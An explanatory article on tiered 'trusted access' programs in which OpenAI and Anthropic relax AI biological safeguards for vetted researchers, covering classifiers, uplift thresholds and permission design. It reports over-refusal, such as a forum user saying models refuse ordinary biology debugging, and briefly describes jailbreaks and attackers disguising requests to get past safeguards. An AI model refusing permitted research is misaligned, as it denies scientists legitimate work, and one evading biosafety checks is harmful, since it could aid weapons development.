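# Trusted and tiered access to AI for vetted life-science researchers

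## What trusted access is and the problem it addresses

In the life sciences, trusted access is an arrangement under which an AI developer relaxes a model's biological safeguards for users or institutions it has vetted. The developer checks who applicants are, where they work, what they want the model for and how they guard against misuse. The arrangement dates from 2025, when OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, concluded that their general-purpose models might soon help someone build a biological weapon. Both companies blocked the riskier kinds of biological help for all users, including virologists, toxicologists and drug developers. Trusted access is an attempt to give vetted researchers some of that help back.

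OpenAI says in its help page for applicants, *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, that the program aims to give "certain vetted and trusted customers" a less restricted version of its services. The company also concedes there that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for researchers with beneficial projects.

The public default is the set of safeguards that applies to anyone the developer has not vetted. A tier is a level of access, defined by who may use it, which model they get and which safeguards the developer relaxes. The technical difference between tiers can be small. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2, which is open to the public, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which is open to vetted organizations, are the same underlying model. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3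 percent, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The small average gap obscures the safeguards' greater effect in some fields. Anthropic wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that an earlier Fable still did not provide its full capability in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and was not yet usable for professional biology research.

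### Two senders, one question

Dual-use knowledge serves legitimate research and could also serve a weapons effort. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated the components of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. A question about growing the pathogen or purifying the toxin can read the same whether it comes from a legitimate researcher or an attacker, and a competent attacker will word it to look legitimate.

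A better filter cannot solve this by itself. If the vaccine group and the attacker send the same words, a filter that has only the text to go on must block both or help both. Blocking the vaccine group's legitimate request is a false positive, and letting the attacker's harmful one through is a false negative. More training reduces these errors only where the texts differ in a way that helps distinguish them. Anthropic's experience fits this argument. After it retrained Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, the filter intervened about 85 percent less often in the company's tests, but the reduction was mostly in questions about lab results, symptoms and coursework, and professional virology remained blocked.

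Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that most of the help a model could give a weapons effort would come through repeated exchanges over a long time. Weeks of messages may reveal a purpose that a single message conceals. But an attacker who runs a plausible vaccine project from start to finish leaves a record that looks legitimate.

Developers put up with so many false positives because a false negative could contribute to an epidemic, while a false positive denies a researcher an answer and perhaps sets their work back a week. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), an OpenAI representative said of detection, "We basically need, like, near perfection," and added that human monitoring has to quickly catch whatever the automated systems miss.

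Trusted access helps distinguish legitimate requests from harmful ones that look the same by using facts from outside the conversation, such as the sender's employer, project and laboratory controls. These facts make harmful intent more or less likely but don't prove it either way. In September 2026 Anthropic published a large collection of misuse cases, covered in Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* (Campbell, 2026). The company had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Checking only their profession would not have kept such people out.

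### One request, step by step

A member of the public might tell an AI model that a virus is growing poorly in her cell culture and ask what to change.

One safeguard is built into the model through training. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), the company trains its models to refuse plainly harmful requests. On dual-use topics such as virology and genetic engineering, it trains them to offer high-level insight but leave out step-by-step instructions and bench troubleshooting. She is asking for troubleshooting help, so a model with this training would give her only the general reasons why cultures fail.

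Classifiers are separate AI systems that read requests to the model and its answers as they pass, and flag or block those in a restricted category. To build its 2025 classifiers, Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that sorted uses into three categories: prohibited, permissible but also relevant to weapons, and clearly permissible. It then generated artificial exchanges for each category and trained the classifiers on them. The classifiers are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that reliably defeat both the model's training and the systems around it. For Fable 5, Anthropic also deliberately added a safety margin to the classifier's boundary, so it stops some requests that are very probably harmless.

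Companies respond differently when a classifier fires. OpenAI's monitors block the answer and start an automated review, with a human reviewer where needed. Anthropic's system rerouted flagged Fable 5 requests to Claude Opus 5, a model with less biological capability, which answered instead. For the woman with the failing culture, this is gentler than a refusal, but the weaker answer may not help her.

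The remaining layer works after the fact. Offline monitors perform better than live classifiers because they can use more time and computing power, but they cannot stop an answer already sent. Anthropic also uses them to measure how often its live classifiers miss harmful content or flag harmless content. OpenAI users can lose their accounts for misuse, and in egregious cases the company may notify law enforcement.

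Now suppose she works for an organization that has passed the checks. Anthropic's 2025 scheme checked an organization's legitimacy, basic security measures and record of compliance with the usage policy. It then exempted vetted users from particular classifier actions. If an exemption covers her question, the classifier lets it through and the full model answers. Monitoring continues, and Anthropic reserved the right to turn the classifiers back on if it found misuse or work outside the exemption. For the Mythos models, Anthropic keeps data for 30 days by default for this monitoring.

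For a vetted user, the classifiers and the fallback change, but the later review of accounts stays. The developer tries to prevent the model from giving the public dangerous answers, whereas for a vetted user in an exempted field it relies on vetting the user beforehand and noticing problems afterwards.

A model's training complicates trusted access, because exempting users from a classifier achieves little if the developer also trained the model to withhold bench-level detail. Since Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, the difference between Anthropic's tiers presumably lies in the systems around it. OpenAI, which relies on training its models to answer dual-use questions cautiously, wrote in 2025 that it was working on ways to give vetted institutions "maximally helpful models". That probably requires changing how the model itself answers.

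### Uplift and the risk thresholds

Developers tied their strongest safeguards to thresholds based on uplift, which is the ability a person gains from a model beyond what they could do with other available resources. The chemical formula of sarin gives almost no uplift because anyone can look it up, and Anthropic did not design its 2025 protections to stop questions like that. Help with a laboratory process that keeps failing may give a lot of uplift, since a website cannot respond to a user's results.

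Uplift is measured by comparison with what people can do using other resources. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefense experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric, and the participants with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. A similar experiment in 2023, with older models, had found no statistically significant difference.

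People who can write a good plan may still be unable to carry it out in a laboratory. Anthropic's 2024 lab-based pilot, which had only eight participants and used fairly basic protocols, found no evidence of uplift. All the participants did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet, which is weak evidence against the view that the need for hands-on skill will stop novices. The pilot was too small to settle either point. The planning trials support the narrower claim that these models helped non-experts more than a search engine did, and the developers chose to act on that before anyone had shown the same effect in a laboratory.

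In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of security and deployment standards from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The model had done clearly better than its predecessor on weapons-related tests, so Anthropic could no longer rule out that it needed these standards, though the company had not established that it did. OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks for a user. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* says this was the first model the company treated as "High" in biology under its Preparedness Framework.

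Anthropic has since moved to two levels specific to chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. It applied both in its September 2026 *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which describes those models' capabilities and risks.

| Threshold | What a model at this level could do | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 (Anthropic), the trigger for ASL-3 | Significantly assist people with a basic science or engineering background in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Anthropic applied ASL-3 as a precaution from May 2025; CB-1 now covers similar ground for chemical and biological weapons |
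| High in biology (OpenAI) | Give novices with basic relevant training meaningful assistance in creating biological or chemical threats | OpenAI first applied it in July 2025 and has refined the safeguards since |
| CB-1 (Anthropic) | Give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons | Reached, in Anthropic's September 2026 assessment |
| CB-2 (Anthropic) | Let a well-resourced team do without the rare expertise that a novel chemical or biological weapon demands | Not reached, in the same assessment, though Anthropic holds this with some uncertainty |

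The CB-2 finding is the one in dispute. In the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) judged that the model without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced actors but fell short of CB-2. The two statements are compatible, since speeding up an expert team is less than replacing its rarest expertise, but the difference is not large, and Anthropic described the judgment as much less clear. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the later finding relies on human-run evaluations and subjective evidence, and that no third-party assessment was disclosed. The newest automated CB-2 test its reviewers could find was from May.

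That criticism shows that outsiders have little means of checking Anthropic's answer, not that the answer is wrong. An outside group, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is examining the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. At its present level of access, SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

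Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes ASL-3 as mainly about actors with modest resources and expertise. Checking credentials and affiliation screens out most such people. CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams that may have doctorates, a laboratory and an institutional affiliation, so these checks become less useful for trusted access as models approach that level.

### Cheaper access and relaxed access

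Developers also run programs for scientists that don't relax any restrictions, and their names make them easy to confuse with trusted access. Anthropic's AI for Science program gives researchers at academic and nonprofit institutions up to $20,000 in credits over six months. The credits pay only for standard models, and recipients get no exemption from the usage policy, even for research on jailbreaks. The program does vet proposals for biosecurity risk, but passing gets researchers only the credits. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) describes 10,000 seats that are free or cost $15 a month, depending on the usage limit, and a virologist using one has the same default restrictions as the public.

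Relaxed access is not necessarily cheap. Vetted organizations pay from $8 per million input tokens (word fragments used to meter text) and $40 per million output tokens for Mythos 5.2. But a company can also combine relaxed access with financial support. Under Rosalind Biodefense, OpenAI sponsors selected developers' use of GPT-Rosalind, a life-science model it offers through trusted access. The number of scientists a company "supports" is therefore a poor guide to how many can get a virology question answered.

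The designer of a program that relaxes safeguards has to choose first which capabilities to unlock, because that choice determines how much harm could come from admitting one wrong applicant. It also determines which people and institutions should qualify and how much checking they need. The designer then has to decide whether the developer or a body closer to the laboratory does the checking. Terms of use and monitoring depend on all these choices. The designer should also decide how access ends before granting any.

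## Programs run by frontier developers since 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic both began in 2025 by making exceptions for selected customers, and in 2026 they moved to named programs that have their own models. OpenAI trained a separate life-science model that it offers only to vetted organizations, and it runs another program for organizations that want to use its ordinary models for biology. Anthropic releases its most capable model in two versions with different safeguards and uses vetting to decide who gets the less restricted one.

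### OpenAI's Special Access Program

OpenAI announced its plan in a June 2025 statement on biology and later launched the Life Science Research Special Access Program. It links the program to a then-recent post on biosafety and to the system card for ChatGPT agent. The agent came out in July 2025, so the program probably dates from that summer or soon after.

The program is for select institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI, and they apply through their account representative. That probably leaves out many small laboratories. A virologist who pays for her own ChatGPT subscription, for example, is unlikely to have a representative to apply through.

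OpenAI permits its models to give these institutions more detail in dual-use areas, but still blocks answers associated with weaponization or "other acute risks". It does not describe a special model for them. The woman whose virus grows poorly in cell culture might get real troubleshooting help, or she might see no change. OpenAI does not list the dual-use areas, so help with growing a virus could be allowed or blocked.

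### GPT-Rosalind

On April 16, 2026, OpenAI released GPT‑Rosalind, a reasoning model for biology, drug discovery and translational medicine, which is the work of turning laboratory findings into treatments. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a model meant for long, multi-step work, such as reviewing the literature on a drug target, querying databases, forming a hypothesis and planning the experiment to test it. Approved customers can use it in ChatGPT, in the coding tool Codex, or through the API, which lets their own software call the model.

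At first OpenAI admitted only qualified Enterprise customers in the United States. The customers it named at launch included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna, the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific and the Allen Institute, a nonprofit research organization. It also enlisted the consulting firms McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group and Bain to help customers find uses for the model and fit it into their systems. This suggests that OpenAI had in mind large organizations with compliance departments and money for consultants more than small university groups.

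OpenAI first approves an organization for admission after a qualification and safety review. The organization must then restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. OpenAI therefore relies on Moderna to know its own scientists and does not need to know each of them itself.

GPT-Rosalind combines better performance in the life sciences with permission to answer some questions that a general OpenAI model would refuse. The launch post covers benchmarks and workflows at length but does not specify which questions those are, so a toxicologist deciding whether to apply cannot tell whether the model would answer her blocked questions. OpenAI's own figures show a modest and uneven improvement over the general-purpose GPT-5.4, which GPT-Rosalind beat on six of the eleven tasks in LABBench2, a benchmark of research skills.

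OpenAI restricted the model, which reasons over the data, but not the tools it released alongside it. A free plugin for Codex connects a model to more than 50 scientific databases and tools, for tasks such as looking up a protein structure or searching for a sequence. Anyone can use it with OpenAI's general-purpose models. The databases were already public, so restricting the plugin would have inconvenienced researchers without keeping much from an attacker.

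On September 11, 2026, OpenAI moved GPT-Rosalind out of research preview and opened it to eligible organizations worldwide, with published prices taking effect on October 5. OpenAI said that eligible organizations would keep getting the latest Rosalind models as it released them. This spares customers a new application for every release, but a decision OpenAI made about one model may carry over to later, more capable ones. Without another review, an organization whose controls were good enough for the April model could get a model two years later that requires stronger controls.

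### Trusted access to OpenAI's ordinary models

Many biologists want a general model that doesn't refuse their requests and have no need for a specialist one. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is the application form for a tier that lets vetted organizations use mainline models for legitimate biology. OpenAI directs applicants who need its "most bio-capable models" to GPT-Rosalind instead.

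This tier looks easier to enter than the Special Access Program. An organization applies through a web form and can enter "N/A" for its account number if it has no OpenAI account. If it has no signed contract with OpenAI, the standard services agreement applies. But the applicant must be an organization, and the person who fills in the form must have authority to apply on its behalf. The research purpose must also fit the organization's mission. These requirements exclude independent researchers, and probably postdocs acting without their university's approval.

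The approved uses include vaccine and drug development, genomics, public-health work, laboratory support, regulatory compliance, supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence", which presumably means investors examining a biotech company. Several of these involve no laboratory work, which suggests that OpenAI expected its public default to interfere with ordinary professional tasks.

OpenAI approves an organization only for the research activities in its application. A company that applied to work on diagnostics and later starts a vaccine project has to tell OpenAI. The published terms set no renewal date, but OpenAI can ask for more documents at any point during the access period, so a customer might go years without a review or face one within a month. A fixed date would be easier for laboratories to plan around and would guarantee another review.

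The Special Access Program and the newer tier seem to overlap, since both involve fewer restrictions on OpenAI's general models. On the help page and the form, OpenAI does not explain how the two relate. It also does not specify on the form which refusals it lifts for approved organizations, which is probably what applicants most want to know.

### Anthropic's two versions of one model

Anthropic's 2025 classifier exemptions had no product name, and they applied to the same Claude models that everyone else used.

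In June 2026 Anthropic made this exception a separate release by offering one new model in two versions, the public Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. It limited Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners and said it hoped to broaden access later.

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that Anthropic presented the public version, Fable 5, as well ahead of other platforms in drug discovery and scientific research. There was an immediate backlash from AI researchers when they learned that the model fell back to an earlier Opus model for chemical and biological research. The criticism was fair, because a drug developer who bought Fable 5 for its biology would have had an older model answering many of her biology questions.

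Anthropic's design is more exposed than OpenAI's in one respect, because the public and vetted customers share one model. An attacker who bypasses Fable's safeguards gets the same biological ability that Anthropic reserves for Mythos customers, while one who bypasses the safeguards on a mainline OpenAI model still does not have GPT-Rosalind. The protection from a separate specialist model depends on how far it is ahead of the general models, though. Six tasks out of eleven is not a wide margin, and the general models will keep improving.

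Anthropic's approach is probably better for the researchers it admits. They get the company's strongest general model in full, including its coding and data analysis, and each new version when everyone else does. OpenAI has to keep training Rosalind models so that its vetted customers don't fall behind the public.

### The export controls of summer 2026

Export controls disrupted Anthropic's program within weeks, for reasons unrelated to biology researchers. The US government placed these controls, which limit the transfer of goods or technology to foreigners, on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to DIGIT (2026), Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using either model. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic suspended both models for all users.

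Anthropic's trusted access program, as designed, could not satisfy such an order because it vetted organizations, while the order concerned each user's nationality. A Boston laboratory might have passed every biosafety check and still have had a Canadian postdoc who was not allowed to use the model.

The government then lifted the controls. Anthropic planned to bring Fable 5 back worldwide on July 1. With the government's approval, it restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organizations. From then on, a life scientist outside the United States could use Fable 5, the restricted version of the model, but not Mythos 5, the relaxed version.

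### The Life Sciences Verification Program

In September 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and named its biology access the Life Sciences Verification Program (LSVP). Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* introduces the program, which lets life-science professionals use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research and development. Questions from the public about such work still went to Opus models.

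Those Opus models also have safeguards. When Anthropic later published results for a protein design test, it labeled Claude Opus 5.5's score "without safeguards", so the public might not get the same performance even from the weaker model.

Scientists in the LSVP are still subject to all the safeguards outside the life sciences. Security teams apply separately, through the Cyber Verification Program, so a vaccine company that also wants Mythos to write exploits against its own network would presumably have to pass both reviews. Security teams can now apply for advanced capabilities on Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and the Mythos models, whereas Anthropic has named only Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 for the LSVP.

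Anthropic developed its program with the US government and enrolled the first participants through that partnership, but it has not explained whether officials choose participants, check them or only approve a list. OpenAI does not describe any government role in admitting GPT-Rosalind customers. This may explain why the two programs differ in geographic reach. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to some US organizations, and Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government to add more domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible".

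Scientists could not sign up at first. Anthropic said that it expected to open enrollment soon, and IntuitionLabs, a vendor and a less reliable source than Anthropic, called the program invite-only. Enrollment had opened by the time Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, the current version, and Anthropic now tells life-science researchers that they can apply. It describes the recipients of Mythos 5.2 as vetted organizations but described those of Mythos 5.1 as vetted "individuals and organizations", so it is unclear whether a researcher can get access without an organization.

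Secondary reports describe two kinds of LSVP grant. A standard grant covers a whole team and comes up for renewal every year. A high-risk grant covers a single project for six months and removes the blocks on life-science questions. Anthropic mentions neither grant in its Mythos 5.1 announcement or on its Mythos 5.2 product page, so these details are unconfirmed.

### What two laboratories could get, and when

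In April 2026, OpenAI was admitting only US customers to GPT-Rosalind, so a vaccine company in Lyon could not apply even if its biosafety record was identical to that of a Boston company that could. If the Lyon company already had a contract with OpenAI, it could ask its account representative about the Special Access Program.

In June both companies could use Fable 5, with an older model handling their virology questions, until the export controls cut off their access. They could expect to regain it on July 1. In September the Boston company may have gained access to Mythos 5.1, if it was among the first participants. The Lyon company could not get Mythos 5.1, but it could finally apply for a specialist model about ten days later, when OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind worldwide.

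For most of 2026, the Lyon company's access depended more on its location than on anything a biosafety officer would check. This was partly ordinary caution, since companies often start previews in one country. The limit on Mythos was different because Anthropic needed to work with the US government before admitting partners abroad.

The table lists each developer's programs in order. A dash marks a detail missing from the developer's description of the program.

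| Tier | Model | Unit admitted | Countries | Renewal | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Life Science Research Special Access Program (probably from mid-2025) | OpenAI's existing models | Select institutions with a service agreement | – | – | More detailed answers in dual-use areas; weaponization stays blocked |
| OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind (April 2026) | GPT-Rosalind, including later versions | Organization, which limits use to approved users | United States; worldwide since September 11, 2026 | – | Access to a specialist life-science model |
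| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research | Mainline models | Organization, for the activities in its approved application | – | No fixed date; OpenAI can ask for new documents at any time | Use of mainline models for approved biology work; OpenAI does not list the safeguards it relaxes |
| Anthropic: classifier exemptions (2025) | Claude models under ASL-3 | Vetted customers | – | – | Particular classifier actions no longer apply |
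| Anthropic: limited release of Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Mythos 5 | Small group of vetted partners | US organizations only, once access resumed after the export controls | – | Relevant safeguards lifted |
| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program (September 2026) | Mythos 5.1, then Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organizations, possibly also individuals; reportedly a whole team or a single project | US organizations only in September 2026, with foreign partners planned | Reportedly yearly, or six months for high-risk projects; unconfirmed | Life-science safeguards suited to professional research; all other safeguards stay |

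## Choosing which biological capabilities to unlock

A developer that relaxes its biological safeguards has to decide who may receive each kind of help its model can give: everyone, all vetted users, vetted users working on an approved project, or nobody. OpenAI and Anthropic have published parts of how they decide, and together those parts form a workable procedure.

### From a list of capabilities to a decision

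The developer starts by listing the capabilities that would help scientists and those that would help attackers. Scientists can name the tasks they want help with, but the attacker's list takes more work. OpenAI's 2025 *ChatGPT agent* system card describes how the company made one. With outside experts, OpenAI mapped how someone might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus and use it as a weapon, and recorded dozens of techniques. It marked a step as critical if an attacker could not easily do without it, several kinds of attacker would need it, and AI could play a central part in it. These criteria narrow the problem, because help with a step that attackers can skip matters much less, even if it sounds alarming.

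The developer then estimates how many legitimate researchers need the help and how much they lose under the public default. Benchmarks give a rough idea of the benefit. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the June version of the company's specialist model scored 63.2 percent on a test of how changes to real laboratory protocols affect their results, compared with 55.8 percent for the general GPT-5.5. OpenAI counts this as a beneficial capability, but in the same document it counts skill at finding and fixing errors in laboratory protocols as evidence of weapons risk. The two tests probably measure much the same skill, so a developer can't sort capabilities into good and bad without asking who would gain from them.

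Uplift also depends on who is asking. OpenAI had seven biosafety and biosecurity experts spend three to five hours each with a version of ChatGPT agent that would not refuse them. They expected it to help especially graduate students and researchers from neighboring fields, because they have the laboratory experience and judgment to use its answers. The agent still got details wrong in ways that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months. These are expert opinions, the kind of subjective evidence that MCNAIR criticized in Anthropic's later assessment. If the experts are right, their finding complicates trusted access, since graduate students with laboratory experience are among the people it is meant to serve.

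Help that an attacker can easily get elsewhere adds little uplift. When OpenAI's outside testers tried to design new biological threats with the agent, they found that it summarized the published literature well but gave no significant uplift beyond existing resources. Published information can still be hard to find, though, because an attacker can't use a detail in an obscure paper without knowing the paper exists. Two virologists from SecureBio noted that the agent's accurate citations made such papers easier to find. The developer should therefore compare its model with what a particular kind of attacker could realistically find without it, and repeat the comparison as other models improve.

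Invented numbers can show how the estimates combine. Suppose that a capability is worth $1,000 to each legitimate user, and that it raises an attacker's chance of causing $100 billion in damage by one in 10,000. Each attacker then adds $10 million in expected damage, so unlocking the capability is worthwhile only for a group with fewer than about one attacker per 10,000 users. Vetting could plausibly achieve that. If the capability instead raises the attacker's chance by one in 100, the limit becomes one in a million, and no background check can establish that a group is that safe. But if the same capability is worth $100,000 to each of a few vaccine teams, the limit for those teams goes back to one in 10,000, which is the argument for approving individual projects.

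Nobody knows the real numbers well enough to run this calculation, but it shows why a capability with little uplift should be open to everyone, and why one with high uplift and almost no legitimate use should stay closed even to people with excellent credentials. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also treats a tool's risk level and a user's legitimacy as separate elements. A developer should keep them separate too, because a trustworthy applicant makes misuse less likely without making the capability less dangerous.

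### OpenAI's line between dual-use detail and weaponization

In 2025 OpenAI sorted biological content into three main categories. Low-risk dual-use content is general explanation that would not directly equip anyone to run an experiment. High-risk dual-use content is any meaningful help with the "design, modification, propagation, stabilization, or operational deployment" of a self-replicating biological agent, whether for a vaccine or a weapon. Weaponization content is help that OpenAI associates with real weapons programs and thinks unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as optimizing an attack or hiding an order from the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous sequences.

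The public gets only the low-risk content, and trusted access adds detailed answers in the high-risk category. Weaponization stays blocked for vetted users, as do the "other acute risks" that OpenAI excludes from its Special Access Program. OpenAI similarly trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully enable weaponization, but not sophisticated biology questions.

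OpenAI's published line is least clear about the research that biologists argue about most. A virologist may want to modify a virus in the laboratory so that it spreads more easily, to learn which natural mutations to watch for. Because she wants help with modification and has a scientific purpose, her request looks like high-risk dual use by OpenAI's definitions, and a vetted user could get a detailed answer. But OpenAI might instead block the request as an acute risk, a term it does not define, so a university deciding whether to apply can't tell how such requests would be treated.

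Toxins also fall outside OpenAI's high-risk category as worded, because they don't replicate, even though some are deadly in tiny amounts. OpenAI published only the parts of its taxonomy it considers most important, and the rest may cover toxins.

Weaponization is also not always clear-cut. A biosecurity group that tests DNA screening has a good reason to study how dangerous orders get past it, and biosecurity is one of the uses that OpenAI approves for vetted organizations. The word "malicious" in the GPT-Rosalind rule doesn't settle such cases, because a model can't reliably infer intent from a request.

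OpenAI has a reason to be vague, since publishing an exact boundary would show attackers how to word their requests. The company says it keeps details useful to attackers out of its public safety summaries. It could still give approved customers a fuller list under contract, which would answer most of the objections above.

Even a precise definition would be hard to apply. OpenAI tested the monitor that separates high-risk dual-use and weaponization content from other biology, using deliberately difficult examples labeled by biology experts. The monitor caught about 84 percent of what it should have flagged, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. It should perform better on ordinary traffic. But the test covered only the boundary for the public. For vetted users, the relevant boundary is between high-risk dual use and weaponization, and OpenAI reported no comparable figures for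 it.

### Hazard scales a developer could borrow

A developer doesn't have to invent its own definitions. For years the obvious source was US policy on dual-use research of concern and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, which the government combined into one policy in 2024. On July 20, 2026, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced that policy and the older policies it was based on.

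The new policy drops the earlier list-based approach and defines "dangerous gain-of-function" research by what an experiment does. It covers seven outcomes:

- making an agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a host population more susceptible
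- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

An experiment must also be capable of causing serious harm to society. The government will not fund research that seeks one of these outcomes or has a substantial risk of producing it. If the outcome is only possible, an independent body must review the work before an agency can fund it.

These definitions would fill some gaps in OpenAI's line. They include biologically derived toxins, and they put the virologist's request for a more transmissible virus in the forbidden category. Moving away from lists also suits AI models, because they can help with agents that aren't on any list.

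They are less useful as a rule for what a model may answer. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. A developer that followed the policy literally could let a model produce a design that no federal grant would pay anyone to build. The funding bans also apply only to federal money. Institutions that receive any must screen all their life-science research, but companies that take none are only encouraged to do so.

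The policy's details are unsettled. Funding agencies have until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance to institutions, which have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review bodies. In late July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the main US funder of medical research, described implementation as still in progress. Some infectious-disease experts also think the policy goes too far, and warn in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that it could weaken preparation for future outbreaks. A developer that copied the categories into its safeguards would be relying on a disputed policy and applying an American funding decision to customers abroad.

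The other candidate is a scale for data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, or BDLs, according to what a model could learn from the data:

- BDL-0 is the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions.
- BDL-1 could teach a model the general patterns of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.
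- BDL-2 concerns properties such as host range in virus families that can cause pandemics in animals.
- BDL-3 concerns transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to treatment in families likely to infect humans.
- BDL-4 concerns variants with greater transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion than known natural strains, in families likely to cause human pandemics.

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 researchers backed an appeal to prevent harmful uses of AI in biology, which included support for controls on data. The five levels are one team's proposal for how to design such controls, though the researchers are sometimes wrongly described as having endorsed them. Jassi Pannu, who worked on both papers, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that no expert-backed guidance exists on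 which data is risky, so some developers make their best guess about which viral data to leave out of training.

The BDLs usefully classify data by both viral property and virus family. A request about host range in a plant virus would rank well below one about immune evasion in a family that has caused human pandemics. The US policy does not grade its seven outcomes this way. But the levels cover only viruses, not bacteria or toxins, and they rank data, whereas a developer needs to rank requests. A student who asks why some viruses spread through the air is asking about a BDL-3 property, yet the answer is in any textbook. A developer would also have to measure how much practical detail a request calls for.

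The ranking also depends on Bloomfield and colleagues' untested assumption that measurements of what viruses do are especially important for building dangerous capabilities. They note, however, that several models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If that approach works well enough, some data now at the bottom of the scale would have to move up.

### Permission by topic, task or project

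The developer also has to choose what a permission applies to. Permission by topic is the easiest to automate. Anthropic's public safeguards largely work this way, blocking whole fields such as virology. Its Life Sciences Verification Program also grants permission by topic. Anthropic now says the program covers Claude Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos, with safeguards "more permissive for biology-related work".

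Filtering by topic blocks too much legitimate work. In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user complains that since GPT-5.6 the company's tools have often refused to debug code, search for papers or summarize results in biology. This is one person's account, but it describes the kind of error to expect from a filter based on subject matter. Such a filter can also miss dangerous requests. OpenAI's expert testers tried tasks that included disguising purchases of dangerous materials, and a message about a purchase may not mention biology.

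Permission by task depends on what the user wants done, such as explaining a concept, writing a protocol or finding out why an experiment failed. OpenAI's public default in 2025 took this approach by withholding step-by-step instructions. But the same task, such as fixing a failed culture, can be harmless with baker's yeast and dangerous with a pandemic virus, so a task permission has to specify the organism too.

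Approving access by project does the most to distinguish between people who send identical requests. OpenAI does this in the tier for its ordinary models, and its reviewers check whether GPT-Rosalind is being used for the approved purpose. Anthropic reportedly also grants access for single high-risk projects.

However, applicants write their own project descriptions, and a broad one restricts very little. "Biomedical research", which is on OpenAI's list of possible uses, could cover almost anything a virologist might ask. A narrow description can delay research, because a scientist may need a new approval to pursue an unexpected result. A real vaccine project may also include many of the steps an attacker needs, so work that stays within the project isn't necessarily safe.

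Topics make sense for the public default, where the developer knows nothing about the user and has to decide quickly. A combination of task and organism is more precise, which suits the general vetted tier. Project approval takes much more human work, so the developer should save it for the few capabilities where one bad user could do very serious harm.

### Eight types of request, sorted

The table applies the procedure to eight types of request. The placements are judgments, and OpenAI and Anthropic may draw some of them differently.

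| Type of request | Who gets help | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical interpretation, such as explaining lab results | Everyone | Very many people need it, and it gives an attacker almost nothing |
| Debugging code that analyzes ordinary genomic data | Everyone | Any good coding model can do it, and blocking it disrupts everyday research |
| Enzyme engineering | Vetted users | It has great medical and industrial value, but some toxins are enzymes, so a public filter can't safely allow the whole topic |
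| Virology methods | Vetted users; project approval for viruses with pandemic potential | Vaccine and diagnostics laboratories need it daily, but it includes steps an attacker can't skip |
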